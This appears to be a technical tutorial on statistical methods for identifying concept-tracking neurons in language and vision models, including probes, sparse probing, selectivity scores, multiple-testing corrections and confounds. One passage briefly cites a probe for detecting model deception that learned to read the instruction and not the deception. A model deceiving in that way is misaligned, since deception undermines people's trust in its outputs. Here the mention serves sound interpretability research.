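The main advantage of mutual information is that it assumes no particular shape for the relationship between activation and concept. If a neuron's activation is −1 on two of four cities, +1 on the other two, and 0 on everything else, the difference of means is zero even though the activation perfectly separates cities from everything else. Mutual information gives this neuron the maximum score of 1 bit. However, real activations are continuous, so the probabilities have to be estimated, and the estimate is noisy when there are few examples.

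The table gives the scores of the two neurons under each rule.

| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | 2.25 | B |
| Difference of means after z-normalisation | 2 | 0.76 | A |
| IoU, δ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A |
| IoU, δ = 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | A |
| IoU, δ = 5 | 0 | 0.25 | B |
| Average precision | 1 | 0.63 | A |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 0.14 | A |

A ranks above B on most of the scores, and it is the better choice for recognising cities in general. But B may well be a neuron for Paris, and a researcher who looked only at the top of the ranking could miss it.

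### Probe weights and duplicated neurons

Now add neuron C, an exact copy of A. Every score above gives C the same value as A, so a researcher who keeps the top two neurons may get the same information twice. A probe trained on all the neurons together can take such overlap into account, and its weights can serve as scores. The usual probe is a logistic regression that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_w \log P_\theta(c_w \mid \mathbf{z}(w)) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

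Here **z**(*w*) holds the activations of all neurons on token *w*, and *c*_w is the correct label. The first term penalises poor predictions, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. Setting λ₂ to zero gives the L1 penalty that Radford and colleagues used to find the sentiment neuron. Setting λ₁ to zero gives the L2 penalty, which Lakretz and coauthors used, and keeping both penalties gives the elastic net. In each case, a neuron's score is the absolute value of its weight.

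Since A and C always have the same activation, the probe's predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. Suppose the sum is 2. The penalties for different ways of splitting it, leaving out λ₁ and λ₂, are:

| Weight on A | Weight on C | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same for every split, so the outcome depends on the training algorithm. An algorithm that adjusts one weight at a time puts all the weight on whichever neuron comes first. Gradient descent from equal starting weights keeps the two weights equal. If C were a slightly weaker copy, with a smaller gap between the two groups, L1 would put all the weight on A. An L1 ranking can therefore place one neuron at the top and a nearly identical one at the bottom.

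An L2 penalty splits the weight equally between duplicate neurons, and so does the elastic net when the copies are exact. This keeps both neurons in the ranking but lowers their scores. A third neuron with a weight of 1.2 and no duplicate would rank above both, even though neuron A might get a weight close to 2 without its duplicate.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, chose the elastic net as a compromise between L1 and L2 because they expected some properties of language to depend on a few specialised neurons, which L1 favours, and others on groups of correlated neurons, which L2 preserves. They then selected the neurons with the largest absolute weights until these made up a given share of the total absolute weight. With weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first neuron makes up 50% of the total and the first two make up 80%. For a task with many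 labels, such as part-of-speech tagging, they raised the share in small steps and at each step added the new top neurons for every label.

They applied this to pre-transformer translation and language models and found that conjunctions and determiners depended on fewer neurons than verbs and locations did.

The method requires choosing λ₁ and λ₂, and the probe's accuracy is little help in doing so. On English parts of speech, all combinations of penalties up to 10⁻⁵ gave an accuracy between 93.40% and 94.01%. Dalvi and colleagues chose 10⁻⁵ for both. Stronger L1 penalties lowered accuracy (λ₁ = 10⁻³ gave about 83%), which ruled out some values, but the weaker penalties can produce different rankings with nearly the same accuracy.

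It is also worth checking that the probe has learned something before ranking neurons by its weights. Dalvi and colleagues tested 12 combinations of task, language and model. In two of them, both in French, the probe was less accurate than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag.

A large probe weight doesn't guarantee that a neuron follows the concept. Suppose one neuron's activation is the concept plus some noise, and another's is that same noise alone. The probe can subtract the second from the first and recover the concept exactly, so both get large weights, although the second neuron is unrelated to the concept. A difference of means would give the second neuron a score near zero.

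### Selecting a group step by step

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that weights were a fragile basis for ranking because they depend on the penalty, the variance of each neuron and the correlations between neurons. They proposed scoring a whole set of neurons by how well a probe can predict the labels of new examples from that set alone. If *D* is the set of all neurons, the best set of at most *k* is

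$$S^\star = \underset{S \subseteq D,\ |S| \le k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\left(v_i \mid \mathbf{h}_{i,S}\right)$$

where *v*ᵢ is the correct label of example *i* and **h**ᵢ,S is its activations on the neurons in *S*. The logarithm rewards justified confidence. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 gets −0.11 for that example, and one that gives it 0.5 gets −0.69.

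Trying every set of neurons is impractical, and even a greedy search, which starts with the best single neuron and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the score most, requires training many probes. BERT, the language model in the study, has 768 neurons per layer, so a greedy search would train 768 probes to choose the first neuron, 767 to choose the second, and about 37,000 in total to choose 50.

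They got around this with a probe that needs training only once. For each label *v*, such as past or present tense, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the activations of all neurons, with a mean vector **μ**ᵥ and a covariance matrix **Σ**ᵥ. To get the probe for a smaller set, they just keep the entries of the mean vector and the covariance matrix that belong to it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label:

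$$p(v \mid \mathbf{h}_S) = \frac{p(v)\ \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}_S;\, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{v,S},\, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{v,S})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\ \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}_S;\, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{v',S},\, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{v',S})}$$

Unlike an L2 penalty, this method leaves out duplicates. Once neuron A is in the set, its duplicate C adds nothing, so the search selects a neuron that adds new information instead. This suits a researcher who wants a small sufficient set, but it is misleading for one who wants to find every neuron that carries the concept.

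A greedy search can also miss neurons that are only useful together. Suppose a concept is present exactly when one of two neurons is active and the other is not. Neither neuron predicts the concept alone, so both score poorly and the search is unlikely to pick either. The Gaussian probe could detect the pattern if given both neurons, because their activations are negatively correlated when the concept is present and positively correlated when it is absent.

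Across 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that on average 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough to predict grammatical properties reasonably well, and that adding more brought diminishing returns. For English tense, two neurons largely separated past from present. The researchers based these judgements on mutual information rather than accuracy. Accuracy would have been misleading in Latin, where the probe averaged just over 65% but always guessing the most common label would have done about as well. The mutual information there was close to zero.

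The main assumption is that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, but Sajjad and colleagues caution that they often don't. This problem is probably worse for neurons inside an MLP than for the layer outputs that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used, because the MLP's nonlinear function pushes many activations to around zero. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) presents another way to reduce the computation needed for the search, using a probe with one set of learned parameters that works for any combination of neurons.

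### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited the number of neurons directly. Their *k*-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most *k* nonzero weights:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\, b} \ \sum_i \ell\left(y_i,\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{a}_i + b\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathbf{w}\|_0 \le k$$

Here ℓ is the classification loss, **a**ᵢ is the vector of activations, *y*ᵢ is the label, and ‖**w**‖₀ counts the nonzero weights. With *k* = 1 the probe picks out a single neuron. Raising *k* shows how many neurons it takes to recognise the concept well.

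They tried several ways of choosing the *k* neurons, including the difference of means, mutual information, L1 weights and the F-statistic, which compares the variation between the two groups with the variation inside them. They added two methods of their own:

- Adaptive thresholding trains an elastic-net probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them, and repeats with ever fewer neurons. It suits a sweep over many values of *k*.
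- Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of *k* neurons and can prove that it has found it. This takes a lot of computation, so it is only practical for small *k*.

The optimal method's guarantee covers only the neurons it is given, and only if it finishes its search. Gurnee and colleagues gave it the top 50 neurons by difference of means and a limit of one minute, which it often reached. In the city example, a filter that kept only one of A and B would keep B, so the optimal method could not select A. Still, the difference of means did almost as well on average as the optimal method in a small fraction of the time, which makes it a sensible first pass.

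They scored each probe on new examples by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A classifier that labels a token a city whenever B is active has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Precision and recall are often more informative than F1. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the concept. The reverse suggests that it represents something broader or is polysemantic. In the largest model, probing for passive verbs identified a neuron with high recall and low precision. It responded to all passive verbs, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles that modify nouns.

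### What sparse probing found

The experiments covered more than 100 concepts in seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters each. The concepts included parts of speech, programming languages, and facts about people, such as their occupation. The findings date from 2023, when the leading models were more than ten times as large as the largest one tested.

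In the early layers, concepts seemed to depend on combinations of polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to any of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each term, the dataset had 2,000 short texts ending in the full term and 8,000 ending in a word pair that shared only one of its words. Many single neurons separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to the term itself.

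Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word pairs, because each neuron responded to a different assortment of other phrases and only the real term activated all three. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They also found that neurons in the first quarter of the layers tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as a simple model of superposition predicts, though they concede that something else could explain this.

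Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to one kind of text, such as French, US patents or the programming language Go. One neuron responded to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use it. For the language neurons, the probes used activations averaged over passages from the European Parliament. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so the researchers also checked individual tokens. The French neuron responded to nearly every token in French text, but it also responded to French names in other languages, so "French text" isn't quite the right description.

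In the smallest model, setting a neuron that tracks French text to zero raised the loss on French by 8% on average and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, it raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has 524,288 MLP neurons, compared with 12,288 in the smallest, and may have several with similar functions.

Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons "seemingly" monosemantic and stress that monosemanticity would be hard to prove, since a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in any reasonable sample. A neuron can also score well even when most of its activations are for something else. One neuron for the titles of scientific papers reached an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were for section headings. In a text with 1,000 title tokens and a million others, a neuron might respond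 to every title token and to 0.1% of the others. That 0.1% looks negligible in a chart of percentages and would rarely appear in a small sample, but it amounts to 1,000 tokens, half of all the tokens the neuron responds to.

Labels chosen in advance can mislead in a similar way. Neurons that seemed specific to players of a particular sport responded to words about that sport in general, and the supposed ice hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada.

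Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but the trend varied by concept. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as the models grew, while those of parts of speech and compound terms hardly changed. Representations of some simple properties of text were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room for separate neurons for finer distinctions. It might have one neuron for abbreviations and another for constants in computer code instead of a single neuron for capital letters.

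The method failed for some concepts. No single neuron tracked false statements, and accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. Even then, the researchers think the probe was detecting the model's reaction to unexpected endings rather than falsehood itself.

Superposition is only one possible reason why a probe using several neurons may work much better than a probe using one. A probe for living female footballers might need three neurons because the model has one for being alive, one for being female and one for football. Like the greedy search, sparse probing can miss neurons that duplicate the selected ones, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the selected neurons and repeating the search to find the others.

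### Saliency and selectivity

None of these scores measures whether a neuron also responds to other concepts. A neuron that follows cities perfectly might follow countries and rivers just as well. In 2026, a group in Berlin proposed a pair of scores, saliency and selectivity. Saliency measures how strongly a neuron follows a concept, and selectivity measures how much of its response belongs to that concept rather than to others on a list.

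Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied this to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. A "grandmother cell" is neuroscientists' name for a hypothetical neuron that responds to a single concept, such as one's grandmother. They took records from a hospital emergency department and used diagnosis codes as concepts. They computed the mutual information between every neuron and every code, then ranked the neurons for each code. If *p* is the share of neurons whose mutual information with code *j* is at least as high as that of neuron *i*, then

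$$\text{surprisal}(i, j) = -\log p, \qquad \text{selectivity}(i, j) = \frac{\text{surprisal}(i, j)}{\sum_{c} \text{surprisal}(i, c)}$$

The method measures saliency by surprisal. A neuron with surprisals of 6, 1 and 1 for three codes has a selectivity of 6/8 = 0.75 for the first code. Unlike SAEs and sparse probes, the method doesn't require training another model.

They ran the search on four prediction tasks and for each task kept the neuron-code pair with the best balance of surprisal and selectivity. The ranks in the table can be calculated from the surprisals and TabPFN's total of 2,304 neurons (12 layers of 192).

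| Prediction task | Diagnosis code | Surprisal | Neuron's rank for that code | Selectivity | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 5 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7 | 0.53 | No |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 1 | 0.30 | No |

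Most neurons weren't selective for any code, and no selectivity exceeded 0.73, so Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells. They call the best neurons moderately selective, which seems fair. Their significance tests assume that neurons and codes are independent of one another, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for a layered network and a hierarchical set of diagnoses.

A more basic problem with surprisal is that it depends only on rank. The top neuron for a code gets the maximum score, log 2,304 = 7.74, whether its mutual information is high or close to zero. Some neuron always ranks first, even for a concept that the network doesn't represent.

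Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, an interactive tool for this kind of search, replaced surprisal with the mutual information itself, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{saliency}(i, j) = \hat{I}(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j), \qquad \text{selectivity}(i, j) = \frac{\text{saliency}(i, j)}{\sum_{c} \text{saliency}(i, c)}$$

where **a**ᵢ is the neuron's activations over the dataset and **b**ⱼ the labels for the concept. A weak association now gets a low saliency even if no other neuron does better. They also replaced the earlier tests with permutation tests, which shuffle the records to see what scores arise by chance. On the same four tasks with a newer version of TabPFN, fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for any code. With 24 layers of 192 neurons, that is at most 46.

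The neurons with the best combined scores were now associated with mental disorders, depressive episodes, heart disease, cancers, obesity and disturbances of fluid balance. None were associated with congenital malformations or transport accidents. The model, the scores and the data preparation had all changed, so it is unclear which change caused the difference, but the earlier finding is evidently not stable.

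Sparse probes found only some of the best neuron-concept pairs and missed the most selective ones. Knauer and colleagues take this as a reason to search every pair. However, the probes chose one neuron per concept based on how well it predicted that concept, which does not favour neurons that respond to no other concepts. They were therefore unlikely to match a search that maximises the two scores directly.

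Selectivity also depends heavily on the list of concepts. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.6 for heart disease and 0.2 for each of two other diagnoses. Its selectivity for heart disease is 0.6. Adding three more diagnoses, each with a saliency of 0.2, lowers it to 0.375, although the neuron has not changed. Accordingly, the 24 broad categories of disease in the ConceptTracer results had higher selectivities than the hundreds of specific diagnoses. Selectivities are therefore comparable only when the lists are of similar size. A neuron can also have a high selectivity for one concept because the concept it really follows isn't on the list.

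## How a unit can match a concept by chance or through a confound

A search through all the neurons of a network always finds a best match for a concept, even if no neuron follows it. Suppose the 239,616 MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B were all unrelated to sentiment and varied independently of each other. If each neuron were correlated with the sentiment labels of 100 sentences, the largest correlation would be about 0.44 in absolute value. With 1,000 sentences, it would be about 0.15.

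### Searching many neurons

These figures come from the Fisher transform, which turns a correlation *r* into artanh(*r*). For an irrelevant neuron and *n* sentences, the result is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 3). A normal variable lands more than 4.6 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, about once in 239,616 draws. So we should expect about one neuron to exceed

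$$|r| = \tanh\left(\frac{4.6}{\sqrt{97}}\right) \approx 0.44 \quad (n = 100), \qquad |r| = \tanh\left(\frac{4.6}{\sqrt{997}}\right) \approx 0.145 \quad (n = 1{,}000)$$

Real neurons are correlated with one another, so the search amounts to fewer independent tries and the largest chance correlation is usually smaller, but not by much. If the 239,616 neurons behaved like only 2,396 independent ones, the value of 4.6 would drop to 3.5, and the largest correlation across 100 sentences would still be about 0.34. When one neuron happens to follow the labels, its near-duplicates tend to follow them too, so ten similar neurons at the top of a ranking may reflect a single coincidence.

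In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after this study, runs a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights. Across the model's layers, some of the main directions of variation correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the 5% significance level.

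As with layers, the simplest remedy is to test the selected neuron on sentences that were not used to select it. If the neuron with a correlation of 0.44 is irrelevant, its correlation on 100 new sentences will lie between −0.2 and 0.2 about 95% of the time. This works well for one neuron, but someone who retests the top 50 at the 5% level should expect two or three irrelevant ones to pass. The second test therefore needs a correction too, though a much milder one.

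A permutation test uses all the sentences at once:

1. Score every neuron with the real labels and note the highest score, *T*_obs.
2. Shuffle the labels among the sentences, score every neuron again, and note the new highest score.
3. Repeat the second step *B* times and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a highest score of at least } T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 shuffles reach the real score, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Each shuffle leaves the activations, and so the correlations between neurons, unchanged, so there is no need to estimate how many independent tries the search amounts to. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, the formula is valid for any number of shuffles, but with *B* shuffles *p* can't go below 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 are just enough to get below 0.05.

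The shuffling has to preserve any grouping in the data. Suppose the 100 sentences contain 2,000 tokens, each labelled with the sentiment of its sentence, and a neuron's activation barely changes within a sentence. Shuffling the 2,000 labels separately would give a maximum chance correlation of about 0.10, but the correct figure is 0.44 because there are only 100 independent examples. *Refit the Probe* (2026) avoids this error by moving whole sequences of labels from one text to another. On a task in which the label is the parity of a string of bits, probes trained on these shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

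### Controlling the share of false matches

Testing the highest score protects against even one false match, which is stricter than many studies need. Someone who wants a list of candidates for further work may accept a few false matches if most are real. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false matches among the selected units. Suppose 500 of the 239,616 neurons have *p*-values below 0.0001. If all the neurons were irrelevant, about 24 would have *p*-values that low by chance, so roughly 5% of the 500 are probably false matches.

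The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure turns this estimate into a rule. One sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

and keeps the first *k* units. The FDR then stays below *q* if the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. With *q* = 0.1, the 500 neurons above would pass, since 500/239,616 × 0.1 is about 0.0002.

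Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a different way of controlling the FDR, called knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a unit, built without looking at the labels. The copies have the same correlations with each other, and with the other units, as the originals do. A probe trained on originals and copies together has no reason to prefer an irrelevant original to its copy. If β is the original's weight and β̃ the copy's, the score is

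$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

For an irrelevant unit, *W* is as likely to be −0.2 as +0.2. The number of units with strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have strongly positive scores. Write *N*₊(*t*) for the number of units that score *t* or higher, and *N*₋(*t*) for the number that score −*t* or lower. The procedure keeps every unit with a score of at least τ, the smallest threshold *t* for which

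$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\, N_+(t)$$

Enkhbayar applied this to a sparse autoencoder for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled for sentiment. Out of 32,768 latents, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With *q* = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed, so at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. The second claim doesn't follow, because a latent can carry information about sentiment and still miss the threshold. Its signal may be weak, or other latents may carry the same information, since the method tests whether a latent adds anything to the others. He also reports that selected latents have 5.4 times the average score of rejected ones, but a large gap is unsurprising because the latents were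 selected by that score.

The guarantee is also shaky because it requires copies that match the distribution of the originals, and Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution. Two of his ten best latents were active on only about 5% and 6.5% of the inputs, so their values were nearly always zero and far from Gaussian. He ran the procedure with a single random seed, so we don't know how many of the 129 latents would still be selected with another set of copies. Knockoffs seem well suited to overlapping latents, but this is a first trial of them.

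### Confounds

More data doesn't help when the concept is correlated with something else in the data. Suppose negative reviews tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.6 between length and negative sentiment, and a neuron has a correlation of 0.7 with length but doesn't respond to sentiment itself. Under a simple linear model, the neuron's correlation with negative sentiment is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. With 100 reviews, this would be hard to distinguish from the largest correlation expected by chance. With 1,000 reviews, that chance maximum falls to about 0.15, so 0.42 would look like strong evidence of a sentiment neuron. Held-out reviews from the same source and a permutation test would both confirm the correlation, because it is real, but neither would show that the neuron is responding to length.

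A researcher who suspects that length is the confound can easily compare reviews of similar length, and the correlation disappears. Thinking of the confound is harder. The ice hockey neuron that looked more like a neuron for Canada came from a dataset about athletes, where sport and nationality are correlated.

Matched pairs remove many confounds. The researcher writes each text in two versions that differ in the concept and as little else as possible, such as "The film was wonderful" and "The film was terrible", and scores each neuron by its average difference within pairs. Topic, length and grammar are then the same in both versions, but any other difference can still mislead. In this example, a neuron that responds only to the word "wonderful" would look like a sentiment neuron unless it was also tested on pairs with other words. Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs had the same statement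 in both versions but different instructions before it, so their probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. It did much worse on role-playing scenarios, as one would expect if it partly relied on the instruction.

### Control tasks

Word identity is the most common confound in studies of grammar. "The" is almost always a determiner, so a probe that can tell which word it is looking at can learn the part of speech as if from a dictionary, even if the network has no notion of determiners. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve like this. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags drawn more often. Every occurrence of the word then got that tag, whatever its context. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels and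 computed

$$\text{probe selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

(This is unrelated to unit selectivity, which compares one unit's responses to different concepts.) A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags.

The activations in the table are from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the figures are percentages. The MLP probes have one hidden layer, which lets them learn nonlinear patterns. Dropout, a common way to constrain a probe, randomly sets some of its inputs to zero during training.

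| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes predict parts of speech about equally well, but the large MLPs predict arbitrary tags nearly as well. Their 97% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout didn't widen the gap in accuracy between the two tasks, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

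Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, so someone comparing accuracy alone would choose the first. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would explain its small lead in accuracy. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better, since selectivity alone can't show this.

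A probe can get a high control score either because it memorises easily or because the activations identify the word very clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses prompts, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations can contain the information needed to predict labels even when the labels are random. This seems right, since a random tag that depends only on the word can be predicted from any activations that identify the word.

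In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. One version of the method trains the probe on a small part of the data, uses it to encode the next part, adds that part to the training data, and repeats. If the probe finds a simple rule early, the remaining labels take few bits, whereas a probe that has to memorise tags word by word needs more bits whenever new words appear, so its total is higher even if its final accuracy is good. Voita and Titov report that their method doesn't need the careful probe tuning that Hewitt and Liang's does.

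Researchers can build control tasks for other confounds too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations copied from a model's written reasoning to help it answer. Copies from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe that predicts success could do well by reading only the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe does by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels in their original order beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. They must therefore have picked up something besides position, though it could be another confound that this control doesn't rule out.

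### Neurons that help a probe cancel noise

A ranking by probe weights has a problem of its own. As mentioned earlier, a probe can give a large weight to a neuron that carries only noise, because subtracting it cleans up another neuron. With *c* for the concept and *n* for independent noise, the two neurons are

$$x_1 = c + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best probe is *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the two tie at the top of the ranking. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. Brain researchers have the same problem when they predict a trait from scans. In an example from *Shared and unique brain network features*, one brain connection equals the trait minus the effect of head motion, and another equals head motion alone. A perfect model adds them with equal weights, so a naive reader would conclude that both are strongly related to the trait.

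Haufe and coauthors proposed a correction in 2014. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, which uses it to locate the brain areas behind a speech decoder, gives the formula as

$$\mathbf{A} = \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_x\, \mathbf{W}\, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

Here **W** holds the probe's weights, **Σ**ₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and **Σ**_ŝ is the covariance of the probe's outputs. With a single output, this gives each neuron's covariance with the output, divided by the variance of the output. Suppose *c* has a variance of 1 and *n* a variance of 4. Then

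$$\mathbf{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and *x*₂ drops to the bottom, where it belongs in a catalogue of neurons that follow the concept. For someone who wants an accurate detector, though, *x*₂ is well worth keeping. With this much noise, *x*₁ alone has a correlation of only 0.45 with the concept, and adding *x*₂ makes the prediction perfect.

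If the probe is an ordinary least-squares regression without a penalty, **Σ**ₓ**W** is the covariance between each neuron and the labels. For a concept that is either present or absent, that covariance is proportional to the difference between the neuron's average activations with and without the concept. The corrected ranking is therefore the same as the ranking from Probeless, the simplest score. With other probes the two rankings can differ, but probably not by much if the probe is accurate. The correction also doesn't remove confounds, because a neuron that follows review length will covary with the output of a probe that relies on length.

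### Top examples from one dataset

Many researchers start with a neuron rather than a label, look at the inputs that activate it most, and name whatever these have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this with four collections of sentences. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset described events and began with a date, and those from novels showed characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone with only one of these collections would have had a convincing explanation and no reason to doubt it.

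To see how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how each set was chosen. The table gives the share of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns are mostly real, since random sentences rarely had any. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the network uses that neuron for anything in particular. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

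Bolukbasi and colleagues give a plausible explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, which a linear classifier could separate from the others with high accuracy, so the farthest sentences differ from one dataset to the next. Unusual sentences contribute to the illusion, although it persisted without them. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction, and another found 1.6.

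Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily across the groups. This happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of the neuron–word pairs, far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing explanations on several datasets. Their check also shows the value of using the whole range of activations instead of only the top ten.

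The study used BERT's layer outputs, where there is little reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. Neurons inside the MLPs might do better than random directions, so we can't generalize the 80% and 82% figures to all neurons.

### When selectivity measures disagree

Even with one dataset and one concept, whether a unit appears selective can depend on the measure of selectivity. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They used the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, about 720 for each of its 1,000 classes.

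A hypothetical unit might have an activation of 11 on 72 of the 720 photographs of lamps, 10 on 7,200 of the roughly 720,000 other photographs, and 0 on the rest. It would miss nine in ten lamps, and about 99% of the photographs that activate it would show no lamp.

| Measure | How to compute it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of lamps among the 60 most activating photographs | 1.00 |
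| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (μ_lamp − μ_other) / (μ_lamp + μ_other) | 0.83 |
| Recall with perfect precision | Share of lamps that activate the unit more than any other photograph does | 0.10 |
| Maximum informedness | Highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any threshold | 0.10 |

Specificity is the share of photographs without a lamp that stay below the threshold. Precision in this sense covers only 60 photographs, so it doesn't measure how many lamps the unit misses. CCMAS compares average activations, which are 1.1 for lamps and 0.1 for everything else, so it isn't affected by there being 1,000 times as many photographs without lamps.

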